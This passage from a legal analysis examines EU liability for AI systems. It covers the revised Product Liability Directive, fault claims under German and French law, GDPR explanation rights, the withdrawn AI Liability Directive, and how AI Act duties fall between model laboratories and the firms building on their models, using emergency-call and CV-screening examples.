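| Oversight design and test results | Operators could confirm a ranking with one click, and the provider never tested them under pressure | That a careful operator would have noticed the heart attack |
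| Log | The software scored the call at 0.06 and ranked it last, and the woman waited twelve minutes | Why the score was so low |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Other callers with poor language skills had the same problem | That the delay killed this woman |
| Medical records and an expert opinion | How much the delay reduced her chance of survival | Whether the software was defective |

The software had been in use for only a week when the woman called, so monitoring reports from later months would be the most useful. They could show a pattern not yet visible in January.

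The documents can also help the provider. A careful risk file may show that the provider considered several designs and chose the one that would save the most lives. This may persuade the court that the software was as safe as anyone could expect, though it does not excuse a defect, since the Directive does not require fault. The log would support the provider's argument that the centre caused the wrong ranking by raising the threshold.

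The family could answer with the test in which a fluent speaker repeats the woman's words. If the score rises to 0.30, the software would have ranked the call as urgent even at the centre's threshold of 0.08, had it recognised her speech properly. This failure would then have contributed to the wrong ranking. Because poor recognition is a defect in the software, the provider would have to pay in full despite the centre's mistake. If the score stays at 0.06, the family would need another explanation.

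They would still have to show that the ranking caused her death. Only four of the 12 deaths a year among missed callers are due to the software, so without more information about the woman, the chance that it caused hers is one in three. That is too low for courts that require a causal link to be more likely than not, and many national courts require even more certainty.

The presumption for typical damage could help the families, because death is a typical result of a delay in treating a heart attack. The provider would then have to disprove the causal link, and would point out that two in three such patients die anyway. If courts accept this as enough, all 12 families could lose, although the software caused four of the deaths. If they do not, all 12 could win, and the provider would have to pay for eight deaths it did not cause. Evidence about the individual patient can avoid this all-or-nothing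 result, for example if a cardiologist can show that this woman had a good chance of survival when she called.

A caller who survives with a damaged heart may have an easier case. Delay usually makes such damage worse, so an expert may be able to say that the twelve-minute delay contributed to it, even if nobody can say exactly how much. The survivor could claim medical expenses, lost income and, where national law provides for it, compensation for pain.

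### Systems with no breach to invoke

The Directive has applied to new products since 9 December 2026, but the AI Act's high-risk duties start almost a year later for Annex III systems and almost 20 months later for products in Annex I. Someone injured by a system sold in between may be unable to rely on a breach of these duties. Because the European Union exempts older systems, this may remain true even after the duties start, and may be permanent.

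| Product and first sale | Liability law | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Call software for private ambulance firms, 1 December 2026 | 1985 directive for copies sold before 9 December | Only after a significant design change |
| Call software for private ambulance firms, 1 March 2027 | Revised Directive | Only after a significant design change |
| Call software for public dispatch centres, 1 March 2027 | Revised Directive | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
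| Call software, 3 January 2028 | Revised Directive | From the first sale |
| Lift with a high-risk AI safety component, 1 March 2028 | Revised Directive | Only after a significant design change |

Other safety laws fill part of the gap, including the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027. A claimant could rely on a breach of either if the rule breached was meant to prevent her injury. But neither law specifies how accurately software must rank emergency calls.

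A claimant can also seek compensation without proving a breach. A court can find the call software defective because it is less safe than the public may expect, and the presumptions for withheld evidence, obvious malfunctions and excessive difficulty in proving the case still apply. She could also cite the AI Act as evidence of what experts already considered good practice in 2027, though the provider would reply that lawmakers deliberately postponed the requirements.

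Claimants may find missing evidence a bigger problem than the lack of a breach. A provider that is not yet subject to the high-risk duties may have no risk file, no results for separate groups of callers and no logs. A court cannot order it to disclose records that never existed, and at that stage the provider does not breach the Act by leaving out a logging function. The claimant might have to rely on other callers' experiences and on tests of a surviving copy of the system.

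The two laws also give providers of older systems conflicting incentives. The AI Act's exemption encourages them to leave the design unchanged, but they may be liable for injuries that result if they fail to supply a safety update within their control. A provider that discovers a dangerous fault should fix it even if the change ends its exemption, because the exemption does not protect the provider from claims.

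### Which countries have adopted the Directive

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Reed Smith's overview found the following situation in about August:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
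| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's law took effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament.

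The Directive generally prohibits stricter or more lenient national rules, but it allows some differences. The law firm Covington (2025), which updated its comparison in August 2026, found that nine countries were keeping the development-risk defence: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some of them exclude particular products. Hungary, for instance, limits the defence for medicines that patients use as instructed. Finland's draft omits the defence, so a manufacturer there would be liable even for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

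Disclosure rules could also differ. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft limits courts to deciding how a company presents existing evidence, and does not let them enforce disclosure with fines. The woman's family might therefore have a better chance of obtaining a table of miss rates by language if they sued in Denmark. A Finnish court could still presume a defect if the company failed to disclose evidence as required.

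Denmark also wants to keep its rules on distributors. Under these rules, a reseller that had supplied the call software would be liable for the damage unless it could show that it was not at fault. It is uncertain whether the Directive permits this, since it makes distributors liable only in narrower circumstances. Denmark argues that its rules impose fault-based liability, which the Directive leaves to national law. The German and Slovak drafts omitted the special rule on waiving recourse against small software suppliers. Germany considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such waivers.

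Injured people in countries that missed the deadline may have to rely on the old national law for now. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, although courts must interpret national law in line with it as far as possible. If that is not enough, a victim may be able to sue the state for the compensation she lost because of the delay.

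## Claiming compensation for fault under national law

Under the Product Liability Directive, the woman's family normally has no claim against the dispatch centre, and a job applicant rejected by software because of her sex has no claim against anyone. These claimants depend largely on fault liability, so they have to prove wrongful conduct as well as damage and a causal link.

Each of the 27 member states has its own rules on fault, and the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies. A provider that sells the same software across the EU may therefore owe damages in one country but not in another.

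### Fault in Germany and France

Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully and at least negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right must pay for the damage. Section 823(1) does not cover purely financial loss, but section 823(2) can. It adds a claim against anyone who culpably breaches a "protective statute", a law that aims to protect other people.

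French law has no such list. Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to repair it, and Article 1241 extends this to negligence.

| Question | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Can a claimant recover purely financial loss? | Only in special cases, such as breach of a protective statute or of a contract | Yes, if the loss is certain and direct |
| What does a breach of the AI Act count for? | It supports a separate claim if the duty is protective, and otherwise helps to show carelessness | Courts generally treat breach of a statutory duty as a fault in itself |
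| Does an employer pay for an employee's mistake? | Yes, unless it proves that it chose and supervised him carefully | Yes, if he made it in the course of his work |
| What if nobody knows whether the fault caused the death? | The family normally gets nothing | The family may get a share of its loss for the lost chance of survival |

Both countries have special rules for public bodies. In Germany, a claim against a public dispatch centre would usually fall under state liability law. If the centre's staff were merely negligent, the family may have to seek compensation elsewhere first, and the centre could argue that they should claim against the software company. In France, administrative courts would decide the claim under their own rules on fault, and Article 1240 would apply only if a private company ran the centre.

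The last row of the table could matter most to the families of the 12 missed callers who die each year. The one-in-three chance that the software caused each death is far too low for a German court, which has to be convinced that the delay killed the particular caller. If a French court valued each lost chance at a third of the full loss, the 12 families together would receive the equivalent of full compensation for four deaths, the number the software caused. But an expert could argue that the wrong ranking lowered each caller's chance of survival from 80 to 70 percent, so that the lost chance was worth only 10 percent of the full loss. The families would then share the equivalent of full compensation for 1.2 deaths.

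German courts also help claimants if the mistake was gross. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a home emergency-call service whose helper lifted a stroke patient onto his sofa and left him there. It held that a service which grossly neglects its duties has to prove that its neglect did not cause the harm. The woman's family could argue that a centre which lets one exhausted operator approve rankings in four seconds is just as careless.

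### Whether the Act's duties protect individuals

Whether the AI Act's duties are protective statutes matters little to this family in Germany, because section 823(1) already protects life. Verfassungsblog points out that even if the duties are not protective, they can serve as benchmarks for how careful a company had to be. But suppose a borrower overpays €2,400 in interest because credit scoring software misread her income. She will probably need a protective statute to sue the software's provider, with which she has no contract.

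Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a two-part legal blog post, sets out the German test. One of the provision's aims must be to protect individuals against the violation of a specific interest, and a claim for damages must fit the general system of liability. Because the Act is EU law, the case law of the Court of Justice is also relevant. The post concludes that the copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models pass this test. It does not examine the duties for high-risk systems, but much of its reasoning applies to them too.

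Supporters of a protective reading can cite Article 1 of the Act, which lists the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights among its aims. They can also cite the 2002 *Muñoz* judgment, in which the Court of Justice let traders sue a competitor over EU quality standards for grapes because private lawsuits make such rules more effective. That argument is stronger if authorities have too few staff to pursue most breaches.

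On the other hand, the Act provides for fines and complaints but, as Wolters Kluwer notes, not for damages. Lawmakers could have included a right to damages, as they did in the GDPR. The Court of Justice has also looked for a "direct link" between the company and the claimant. In its 2023 *Mercedes-Benz* judgment, on cars with illegal emissions software, it found one in the certificate of conformity that comes with every car. Emergency callers and job applicants receive no such certificate for the software that ranks them, although Article 26(11) requires employers to tell applicants that they use a high-risk system.

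A closer precedent concerns breast implants filled with industrial silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the EU rules on inspecting medical devices protect patients, but left it to national law whether an inspection body owes them damages. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the inspection duties as protective. It would be hard to justify treating rules on the accuracy of medical or emergency software differently.

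The answer probably varies from duty to duty. The duties on accuracy, data quality and human oversight protect identifiable people against injury and discrimination, whereas the duty to register mainly helps the authorities. The borrower has the weakest case, because the Act's stated aims do not include protecting people's money. A protective reading would therefore help people with physical injuries most, although they can usually sue under section 823(1) anyway. If German courts reject that reading altogether, the borrower has no tort claim against the provider unless the provider harmed her intentionally. In France she could still rely on the breach as a fault, but would have to prove that it caused her loss.

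### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses CV-screening software first sold in January 2028. In June, 600 men and 400 women apply for eight jobs. The software passes 120 of the men and 40 of the women on to a recruiter and rejects everyone else without anyone reading their CVs. It marks applicants down for career gaps, and one of the rejected women spent two years at home with her children.

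Her best claim is under equality law. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. She doesn't have to show that anybody intended to discriminate. Once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

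The selection rates of 20 percent for men and 10 percent for women would be strong evidence. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large against women would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A small employer's figures would be much weaker evidence. If 30 men and 20 women had applied and the software had picked 6 men and 2 women, the rates would be the same, but a result at least this bad for women would occur by chance about three times in ten.

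A rejected job applicant may struggle to prove discrimination because she sees only her own rejection. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or why. But it added that a refusal to give any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, employees could not understand the pay system and women earned less on average, so the Court required the employer to prove that the system was fair. A court could apply the same reasoning to software whose scores nobody can explain, but the applicant would still need the average figures for women and men.

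The employer cannot avoid the claim by blaming the software. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes employers as the primary liable party for recruitment AI in Germany. If she would not have got the job anyway, the German equal treatment act caps compensation for non-material harm at three months' pay, or €9,000 for a job that pays €3,000 a month. To recover lost earnings, she would have to show that she would have been hired. With 160 candidates for eight jobs, an average candidate who got past the software had a one in twenty chance of being hired. A French court could compensate her for losing that chance, and the compensation would be €1,500 if the job was worth €30,000 more to her than her alternatives.

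Equality law has gaps. At work, the EU directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. If the software gives lower scores to people from a poor neighbourhood, those people have a claim under the directives only if the lower scores put a protected group at a disadvantage. The claim is also normally against the employer, although the fault may lie with the provider that trained the software.

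### What data protection law adds

The GDPR can help the applicant find out why the software rejected her. Article 15(1)(h) gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it.

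According to the Court, the company that processes the data must explain, in an understandable way, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula is neither necessary nor sufficient. It may be enough to tell the person how the result would have changed with different data. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

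The employer might therefore have to tell the applicant that her score was 41, that it would have been 63 without the career gap, and that the software forwards every applicant who scores above 60. She could then show that the gap caused her rejection and argue that such gaps are more common among women. But the ruling entitles her only to the logic of her own case, not to the selection rates for all 1,000 applicants, the log or the provider's test results.

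A job applicant's right to an explanation under the GDPR also depends on whether the decision was automated. An employer whose recruiter examines every CV can argue that a human decided. That argument fails if the recruiter simply follows the AI system's score, because the EU Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient draws strongly on it. Where the GDPR does not apply, Article 86 of the AI Act may give her a right to an explanation.

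Unlike the AI Act, Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to damages, including for non-material harm such as distress. The applicant could claim if the employer rejected her by a purely automated decision that the GDPR does not allow. The GDPR generally allows such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a law permits them, or they are necessary for a contract. In most of these cases, the person must be able to ask for human review.

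She would have to prove the breach, the damage and the causal link. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, though the harm need not be serious. The employer can escape liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. Awards tend to be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people who had lost control of their data in a leak at Facebook. Article 82 also provides no remedy for a badly designed criterion that the employer applies in full compliance with the GDPR. And since the GDPR does not cover dead people's data, it offers little to the family of the woman who called with chest pain.

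### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but would not have created a new right to compensation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a version of the directive updated to match the final AI Act, left national law to define fault and determine which losses can be compensated.

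Under Article 3 of the proposal, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. Unlike the similar rule in the Product Liability Directive, it would have applied before a lawsuit, once the company had refused a request for the evidence, and during a lawsuit it would also have covered companies that were not being sued. A claimant could also have asked the court to order a company to preserve evidence, which would have been useful for logs that companies may delete after six months.

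Article 4 would have let courts presume a causal link between a fault and the system's output. Suppose an update in January 2028 doubles the call software's miss rate for people who speak the local language poorly, from 10 to 20 percent. The provider instructs the dispatch centre to check this rate every month, which would probably have revealed the problem by May, but nobody does. In September the software puts a man having a heart attack at the end of the queue, and he dies before an operator looks at his call. Article 4 would have applied to his family's claim against the centre as follows.

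1. The family asks for the monitoring records, and the centre refuses. A court orders it to disclose them.
2. The records show that the centre breached its duty to monitor the software under Article 26(5) of the AI Act. If the centre ignored a disclosure order during the lawsuit, the court would presume the breach.
3. The family argues that this duty is directly intended to protect callers from such harm.
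4. It also shows that the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the output. Had the centre checked, it would probably have stopped using the faulty version before September.
5. The court presumes that the missing checks led to the wrong ranking, unless the centre disproves it.

The family would still have had to prove that the ranking caused the man's death, because the presumption covered only the link from the fault to the output. The centre could also have blocked the presumption by showing that the family had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove that link.

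A breach of the oversight duties would have fitted the presumption less well. The proposal listed oversight design under Article 14 among the provider's relevant duties, but a confirmation button that is too easy to press affects what the operator does after the software gives a score of 0.06, not the score itself. A family could have argued that better oversight would have led the centre to correct or stop the software earlier, but this would have been hard to show for a call in the software's first week of use.

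Recital 15 would also have been a problem, because it excluded harm from a human assessment if the AI had only provided advice. The provider could have argued that the operator's four-second confirmation was such an assessment. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts could have overcome this problem with the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, because a human who merely follows a score does not really make the assessment.

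The list for providers also left out post-market monitoring under Article 72, though it included failing to correct a system that breaches the Act. The presumption would therefore have applied to a provider that knew of a fault and did nothing, but a provider could have argued that it had no reason to act because it had never collected any data.

### The withdrawal in 2025

In its work programme of February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It confirmed the decision that summer despite objections from some lawmakers and member states. The withdrawal appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to *AI liability directive*, a European Parliament page on the proposal's history.

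The stated reason was at least plausible. Nannini reports that France thought the directive might "do more harm than good", and that Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had no comparable procedure for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit. Czechia pointed out that nobody had presented court cases showing a need for new law.

Some opponents also thought the directive overlapped with existing rules. In May 2025 Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection recommended that Parliament reject it, calling it premature and unnecessary. This view is reasonable for injuries from defective software, since the Product Liability Directive already provides for disclosure and presumptions. It is much less convincing for claims against deployers or for purely financial loss.

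Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that member states would have applied the directive in different ways (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). She was probably right, because the proposal built on national concepts of fault. But their rules also differ without the directive, so her objection is a better argument for a uniform regulation than for doing nothing. The withdrawal also suited the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law. Some critics suspected American pressure instead, and Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament, sued the Commission for access to documents about the decision.

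Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty. In April 2025 he and his colleague Brando Benifei wrote to the Commission that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them. Nannini argues that the withdrawal makes the law more complicated, because small companies must now deal with 27 liability regimes while large American ones can afford the lawyers. The Commission had estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025 by reducing such costs.

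This argument overstates what the directive would have done for companies. It would have set only minimum rules and let countries be more generous to victims, so a company would still have needed advice on fault and damages in each country. Verfassungsblog therefore concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. Victims lost a way to see the evidence before paying for a lawsuit, so some will never sue.

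Even for them, the loss is limited. Duffourc, in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, points out that the proposal did not address how to identify a fault. If a hospital carefully uses an accurate but opaque diagnostic system and it makes a mistake, there may be no fault on which to base a presumption. She expects national courts to adapt their own law, which may work better than EU rules. But courts can adapt the law only if people bring cases, and people who cannot get the evidence are unlikely to do so.

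### What Parliament's studies recommended

The European Parliament commissioned two studies of the proposal, and both recommended that the EU go further. In the first, Hacker (2024) recommended replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state and cover liability for software in general. He also discussed combining strict liability, which requires no fault, with fault liability.

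In the second study, Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, compared four options:

| Option | Bertolini's assessment |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the proposal | Bad, because countries would develop conflicting rules |
| Keep it unchanged | Worse, because it would help victims little and obstruct better legislation |
| Add a specific fault rule for high-risk systems | An improvement, with clearer conditions for liability |
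| Introduce strict liability for high-risk systems | Best |

Under the last option, a single operator that controls the AI system and benefits from it would pay the victim. It could then recover money from others in the supply chain and cover its costs through insurance and the prices it charges. The woman's family would no longer have to work out whether the software company, the dispatch centre or the exhausted operator was to blame.

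Bertolini expects this to eliminate causal uncertainty. It would settle who pays, but a court would still have to decide whether the delay killed the woman or she would have died anyway. Strict liability could also be harsh on small deployers. Verfassungsblog warns that it may be disproportionate for users without technical expertise, who would have to pay for faults they could neither see nor fix. Making the provider the single operator would avoid this, but would give the deployer less reason to be careful with settings such as the alarm threshold.

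The Commission took up neither study's recommendation. It had proposed no replacement by May 2026, according to Chambers, although calls for new liability rules continued that year.

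## Who carries the duties when a general-purpose model is put to high-risk use

A court has to know which duties a company had before it can decide whether the company was at fault. Those duties are easy to identify for the emergency-call software, because one company developed it, sells it and knows what it is for. But many companies now build their software on a general-purpose model from an AI laboratory. Such a company knows what its software is for but can't see inside the model, and the laboratory doesn't know all the ways its model is used.

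The high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model may write poems and rank job applicants. The Act therefore gives these duties to whoever provides a system for a high-risk use, and requires the model's developer to help that provider comply.

### How the split affects each duty

Suppose a firm sells recruitment software that sends CVs to a laboratory's model and returns a ranked shortlist.

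| Duty | What the laboratory lacks | What the firm lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Knowledge of the jobs, applicants and employers | Knowledge of the training data and of weaknesses the laboratory has already found |
| Human oversight | Knowledge of who checks the rankings and how much time they have | A reliable reason for a low score |
| Logging | A duty to keep logs under Article 12, which covers systems and not models | Records on the laboratory's servers |
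| Monitoring and incident reporting | Data on whom the employers rejected | News of changes to the model and of faults that other customers have found |

The firm can still learn a lot by testing the model from outside. It can submit the same CV with and without a two-year career gap and compare the scores. For the rejected applicant in the earlier example, removing the gap would raise the score from 41 to 63. This shows that the gap lowers the score but not why, and the result holds only for the version the firm tested.

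In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats everything a laboratory does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. But a new version may score the firm's applicants quite differently. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives such a change as a case where it is unclear whether the firm has substantially modified its own system.

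Logs are harder to replace. A provider only has to keep the logs it controls, and Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that companies that access a model over the internet typically cannot see the model's logs. The firm can record what it sent and what came back, but if something went wrong in between, the only trace may be in a log that Article 12 does not require the laboratory to keep. Similarly, Article 73 requires the firm to investigate a serious incident but does not require the laboratory to cooperate.

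### Who becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition of the amended text, lists three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else first put on the market: rebranding it, substantially modifying it, or giving a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose. The following procedure combines these with the Act's ordinary definition of a provider.

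1. Check whether the use is high-risk. If it is not, or if the exemption in Article 6(3) applies, nobody has the high-risk duties.
2. If the company developed the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, the company is the provider.
3. If the company took over a system that was already high-risk, it becomes the provider by putting its own name on it or modifying it substantially. After a rebranding, a contract can allocate the duties differently.
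4. If the company took over a system that was not high-risk, it becomes the provider by changing the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.
5. If none of this applies, a company that uses the system at work is a deployer.

The recruitment software firm is the provider at step 2 if it built its own system around the model. If it built on a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, Schnurr still concludes that it is the provider, but at step 4. The employers who buy the software are deployers either way.

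It is harder to say who carries the duties when an employer uses an ordinary chatbot. Suppose a recruiter uploads 1,000 CVs and asks for the best 160. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user determines the specific use and therefore the intended purpose, so the employer may take on the provider's duties. But the intended purpose depends on what the provider says about its product. If the laboratory that developed the chatbot markets it for any use and does not exclude recruitment, the chatbot itself would count as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The laboratory would then have the provider's duties, and the employer would remain a deployer.

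If the laboratory does consistently exclude recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk when the employer gets it, and the employer becomes the provider under step 4. The employer's duties therefore depend on documents that the laboratory wrote and the recruiter has probably never read. As a provider, the employer would have to assess the chatbot's risks, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment. Few employers could do this, so in practice the rule would prevent most of them from using the chatbot to rank applicants.

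The Commission's reading is also demanding for laboratories. A chatbot that counts as high-risk because it can be used for anything would have to meet the requirements for every use in Annex III, including recruitment, exams and credit scoring. A sensible laboratory would exclude those uses instead. Ranking job applicants would then be easily foreseeable misuse, but the laboratory would not have to assess it under Article 9, which binds only providers of high-risk systems.

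Who carries the duties is less clear when staff use a chatbot for only part of the work. Schnurr describes recruiters who rank applicants themselves but have a chatbot summarise CVs or compare degrees, and teachers who use one to draft exam questions. He warns that a low threshold for high-risk use would turn many ordinary users into providers. A high threshold could miss harmful uses, since a summary that omits an applicant's best job can harm her as much as a low score. Splitting the task between several tools should not help an employer avoid the duties, since the draft guidelines treat components that jointly influence a decision as one system, according to Secure Privacy. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should say more about these cases.

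### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

Suppose a company fine-tunes the laboratory's model (trains it further) on 50,000 CVs and sells the result to software firms. Article 25(1) does not make the company a provider of a high-risk system, because it sells a model, not a system. But it could become the provider of a general-purpose model, with its own documentation duties.

Under the 2025 guidelines, whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this criterion as indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, saying that modifiers become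 providers specifically when they exceed the threshold.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation for training is six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If the original model has 70 billion parameters and the laboratory trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and if a CV has 2,000 tokens, the figures are:

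- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Threshold: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Fine-tuning once on 50,000 CVs: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The company uses 1/50,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the company would need 2.5 billion CVs, more than five for every person in the EU. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that few current modifications are expected to qualify.

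A company that doesn't know how much computation the laboratory used, and can't estimate it, applies a substitute threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The example model falls below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its substitute threshold would normally be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 63 times lower than the real one. A laboratory that keeps its figures secret can therefore subject its customers to duties they would otherwise not have, although the company with 50,000 CVs would still be far below the substitute threshold.

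A modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and add that record to the original documentation, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

A high threshold makes sense if the aim is to spare small companies from documenting a model they did not build. But the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how it affects job applicants. If the 50,000 CVs come with past decisions by employers who preferred men, the model can learn that preference with very little computation. A bias in one task also may not count as a significant change in generality or capabilities. The fine-tuning company then has no duty under the model rules to describe its data, and the laboratory can't describe data it has never seen. Software firms that buy the fine-tuned model have to get this information by contract.

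### What the laboratory must hand over

Article 53 requires laboratories to give documentation to companies that intend to build a general-purpose model into their systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and size, and the type and origin of its training data.

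Annex XII does not expressly list error rates or test results. A laboratory could supply everything on the list without telling the recruitment firm how often the model misreads a CV, though it would then struggle to argue that the firm understands the model's limitations. An employer that only uses a chatbot may have no right to this documentation, because it does not build the model into a system of its own.

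The documentation duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and laboratories have until 2 August 2027 to bring older ones into compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since 2 August 2026. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The original list of supplies did not name models, but the 2026 amendments added "AI model", so a laboratory can no longer argue that its product is not covered. For recruitment software, this duty starts with the other high-risk duties in December 2027.

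The exemption for open-source suppliers in Article 25(4) does not extend to general-purpose models. A laboratory that publishes such a model for free may therefore need a written agreement with every high-risk provider that downloads it, including providers it does not know about, even when it has no duty under Article 53 to document the model for builders. Standard terms in the licence are probably the only workable solution.

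Schnurr suggests that an agreement could require the laboratory to describe the risks it has found, its tests and how performance varies between uses. The laboratory would announce updates and newly discovered faults unprompted, because the firm cannot ask about a change it doesn't know of. It would share relevant logs on request when the firm suspects a danger. A trusted third party could examine information too sensitive to give to a customer. Schnurr would let suppliers refuse requests that are not necessary for a specific duty, which is reasonable for a laboratory with thousands of customers.

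Another company may also sit between the laboratory and the firm, as when a firm builds on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses an OpenAI model. Schnurr recommends passing information down the chain of existing contracts and limiting the duty in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning the system. This is practical, since nobody can sign an agreement with a company they can't identify. But a laboratory that sells only through intermediaries would then owe the firm nothing under Article 25(4), and the firm would depend on how well the intermediary had negotiated.

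Under Article 25(2), once someone who repurposes a system becomes its new provider, the first provider no longer has a provider's duties for that specific system but must help the new one. In 2026 the European Union specified that, where relevant, the first provider must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. This help would be very useful to an employer that has become the provider of a chatbot, but the first provider owes none of it if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

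### Whether a clause can take the laboratory out of the chain

Some providers already prohibit high-risk uses in their licences, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. If a laboratory does this clearly and its marketing is consistent with the ban, an employer that uses its chatbot to rank applicants anyway becomes the provider, and loses the right to the documentation and access it would need to meet a provider's duties.

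Defenders of such clauses fairly point out that the employer chose the use, benefits from it and could have bought proper recruitment software. The laboratory may have told customers that it had never tested its chatbot on CVs. It cannot support every customer who ignores its terms, and if it had to, it might raise prices or stop serving companies in sensitive fields. Schnurr adds that if suppliers could not opt out, duties meant for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services whose suppliers don't know how customers use them.

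But making a company responsible does little good if it lacks the means to act. Only the laboratory knows the training data and the faults that other customers have reported. If all leading laboratories excluded recruitment from the permitted uses of their chatbots, some employers would still use them for it. The laboratories would still earn money from each subscription, and systems that nobody had properly assessed would rank applicants.

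A clause excluding a high-risk use is therefore fair if the laboratory means it. A laboratory means it if, for example, it prohibits use in recruitment, blocks customers it finds using the model that way and never advertises that use. It does not if its sales staff help a recruitment firm improve its prompts. The European Commission's draft guidelines partly reflect this distinction by disregarding an exclusion that the provider's own marketing contradicts, but they offer little guidance on a laboratory that sees thousands of CVs arrive each week and says nothing.

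Schnurr would also let suppliers use such a clause to stay outside Article 25(4), unless their conduct or the circumstances show that they knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. He wrote for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although they are not responsible for the paper. His condition about knowledge is a good one, but the exemption has weak support in the text. Lawmakers amended both Article 25(2) and Article 25(4) in July 2026 and provided for an opt-out only in Article 25(2). A laboratory that signs a contract to supply its model for recruitment software should expect to owe assistance, even if its general terms exclude high-risk use.

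A laboratory that bans high-risk use of its model still has the documentation duty in Article 53. It keeps its duties as a model provider when others build on its model, unless it explicitly excludes the EU market, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The ban also does not remove an injured person's product liability claim.

### What builders learn in practice

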